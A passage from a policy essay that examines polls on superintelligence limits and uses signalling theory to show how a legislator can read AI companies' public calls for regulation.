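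The same people answered both British questions in the same week, and their answers differed by 27 percentage points. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference comes from the questions. Asking a company to prove that its product is safe sounds like ordinary consumer protection, and people can support it without expecting any product to disappear. "Outlawing" sounds more drastic, although a law that demanded real proof of safety might stop superintelligence just as completely.

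Gallup's question is useful because it mentions a drawback. Support for rules stayed very high even though respondents were told that AI might develop more slowly. But slower development is a rather abstract drawback. Gallup did not ask respondents to accept later cures, or to stop while China continued, and their answers might have been quite different if it had. The question also concerned rules in general, so the 80% figure does not show support for a ceiling on AI capability.

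The institute's 64% combines people who want to wait before building superhuman AI with people who never want it built. It can therefore support the claim that most Americans oppose building it now, but not the claim that most want a permanent ban. The institute and ControlAI both campaign for limits and chose which survey questions to pay for, though that does not make their numbers wrong.

Trump's own poll may be the most instructive. Before renaming AI, he asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and Stanciuc reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The sample was 25 times as large as the institute's, but the result cannot be generalized to the American public because the president's followers are not typical Americans. The poll also gave them no option to keep the existing name.

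Most people have also thought little about superintelligence, so they can form an opinion from a single word in the question. The renaming will make this worse. If a pollster asks in 2027 whether the government should ban super intelligence, some respondents will think of a machine that could overpower humanity, and others will think of the chatbot that helps their children with homework.

### What a legislator can infer

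Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Such a message can still be useful, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and both gain from saying truthfully which side they will take. Messages between developers in a race are less reliable, as the game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 for games like the stag hunt. In the version described earlier, a developer that intends to advance gets 3 if its rival holds and only 1 if its rival advances too, so it will say whatever makes its rival more likely to hold. A developer that intends to hold will say the same thing, so observers cannot tell the two apart from the announcement alone.

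A costly signal can. It is an action that a sincere company is much more willing to take than an insincere one. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a company would really stop at an expensive limit. Every company of that kind would publish a post calling for limits, and 80% of the others would publish one as well. After reading the post, she should raise her estimate only to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 35%

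Suppose the company also delays a major training run for several months. If 60% of sincere companies would do this and only 10% of the others, the delay by itself would raise her estimate that the company is sincere from 30% to 72%. These percentages are invented, but she should watch what companies give up because sincere companies are more likely to accept such a delay.

Readers also have to work out how much a company gave up by acting. Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak signal if, as some outsiders suspect, it fell in a gap between training runs. Basu reports that in September Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That would be expensive for a company short of money, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

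Formal warnings need similar care. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can sue if a prospectus omits a risk, so companies have a strong reason to list even remote ones. The warning is decent evidence that Anthropic's lawyers did not consider the risk ridiculous, but readers can infer little from it about how large the company thinks the risk is.

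Even so, the legislator can reasonably draw some conclusions from OpenAI's call for limits. It counts as an admission, because OpenAI's leaders have written that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control, and the company will find it awkward to testify later that alignment research makes limits unnecessary. The call also suggests that OpenAI could accept a shared limit, though perhaps only at a level it does not expect to reach soon. She cannot infer that OpenAI will stop if Congress does nothing, or that it would support whatever level she considers safe.

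She can find out more by writing a draft that fills the gaps in the table and asking OpenAI to respond in public. The draft might set a provisional level, name an inspector with access to training runs, and require the company to stop while the inspector reviews its safeguards. An objection to the number would prove little, since every available measure has serious faults and the company may know of a better one, in which case it should be able to propose that measure and a number. If OpenAI rejects every level and every inspector without offering its own, Downes's reading will look much stronger.
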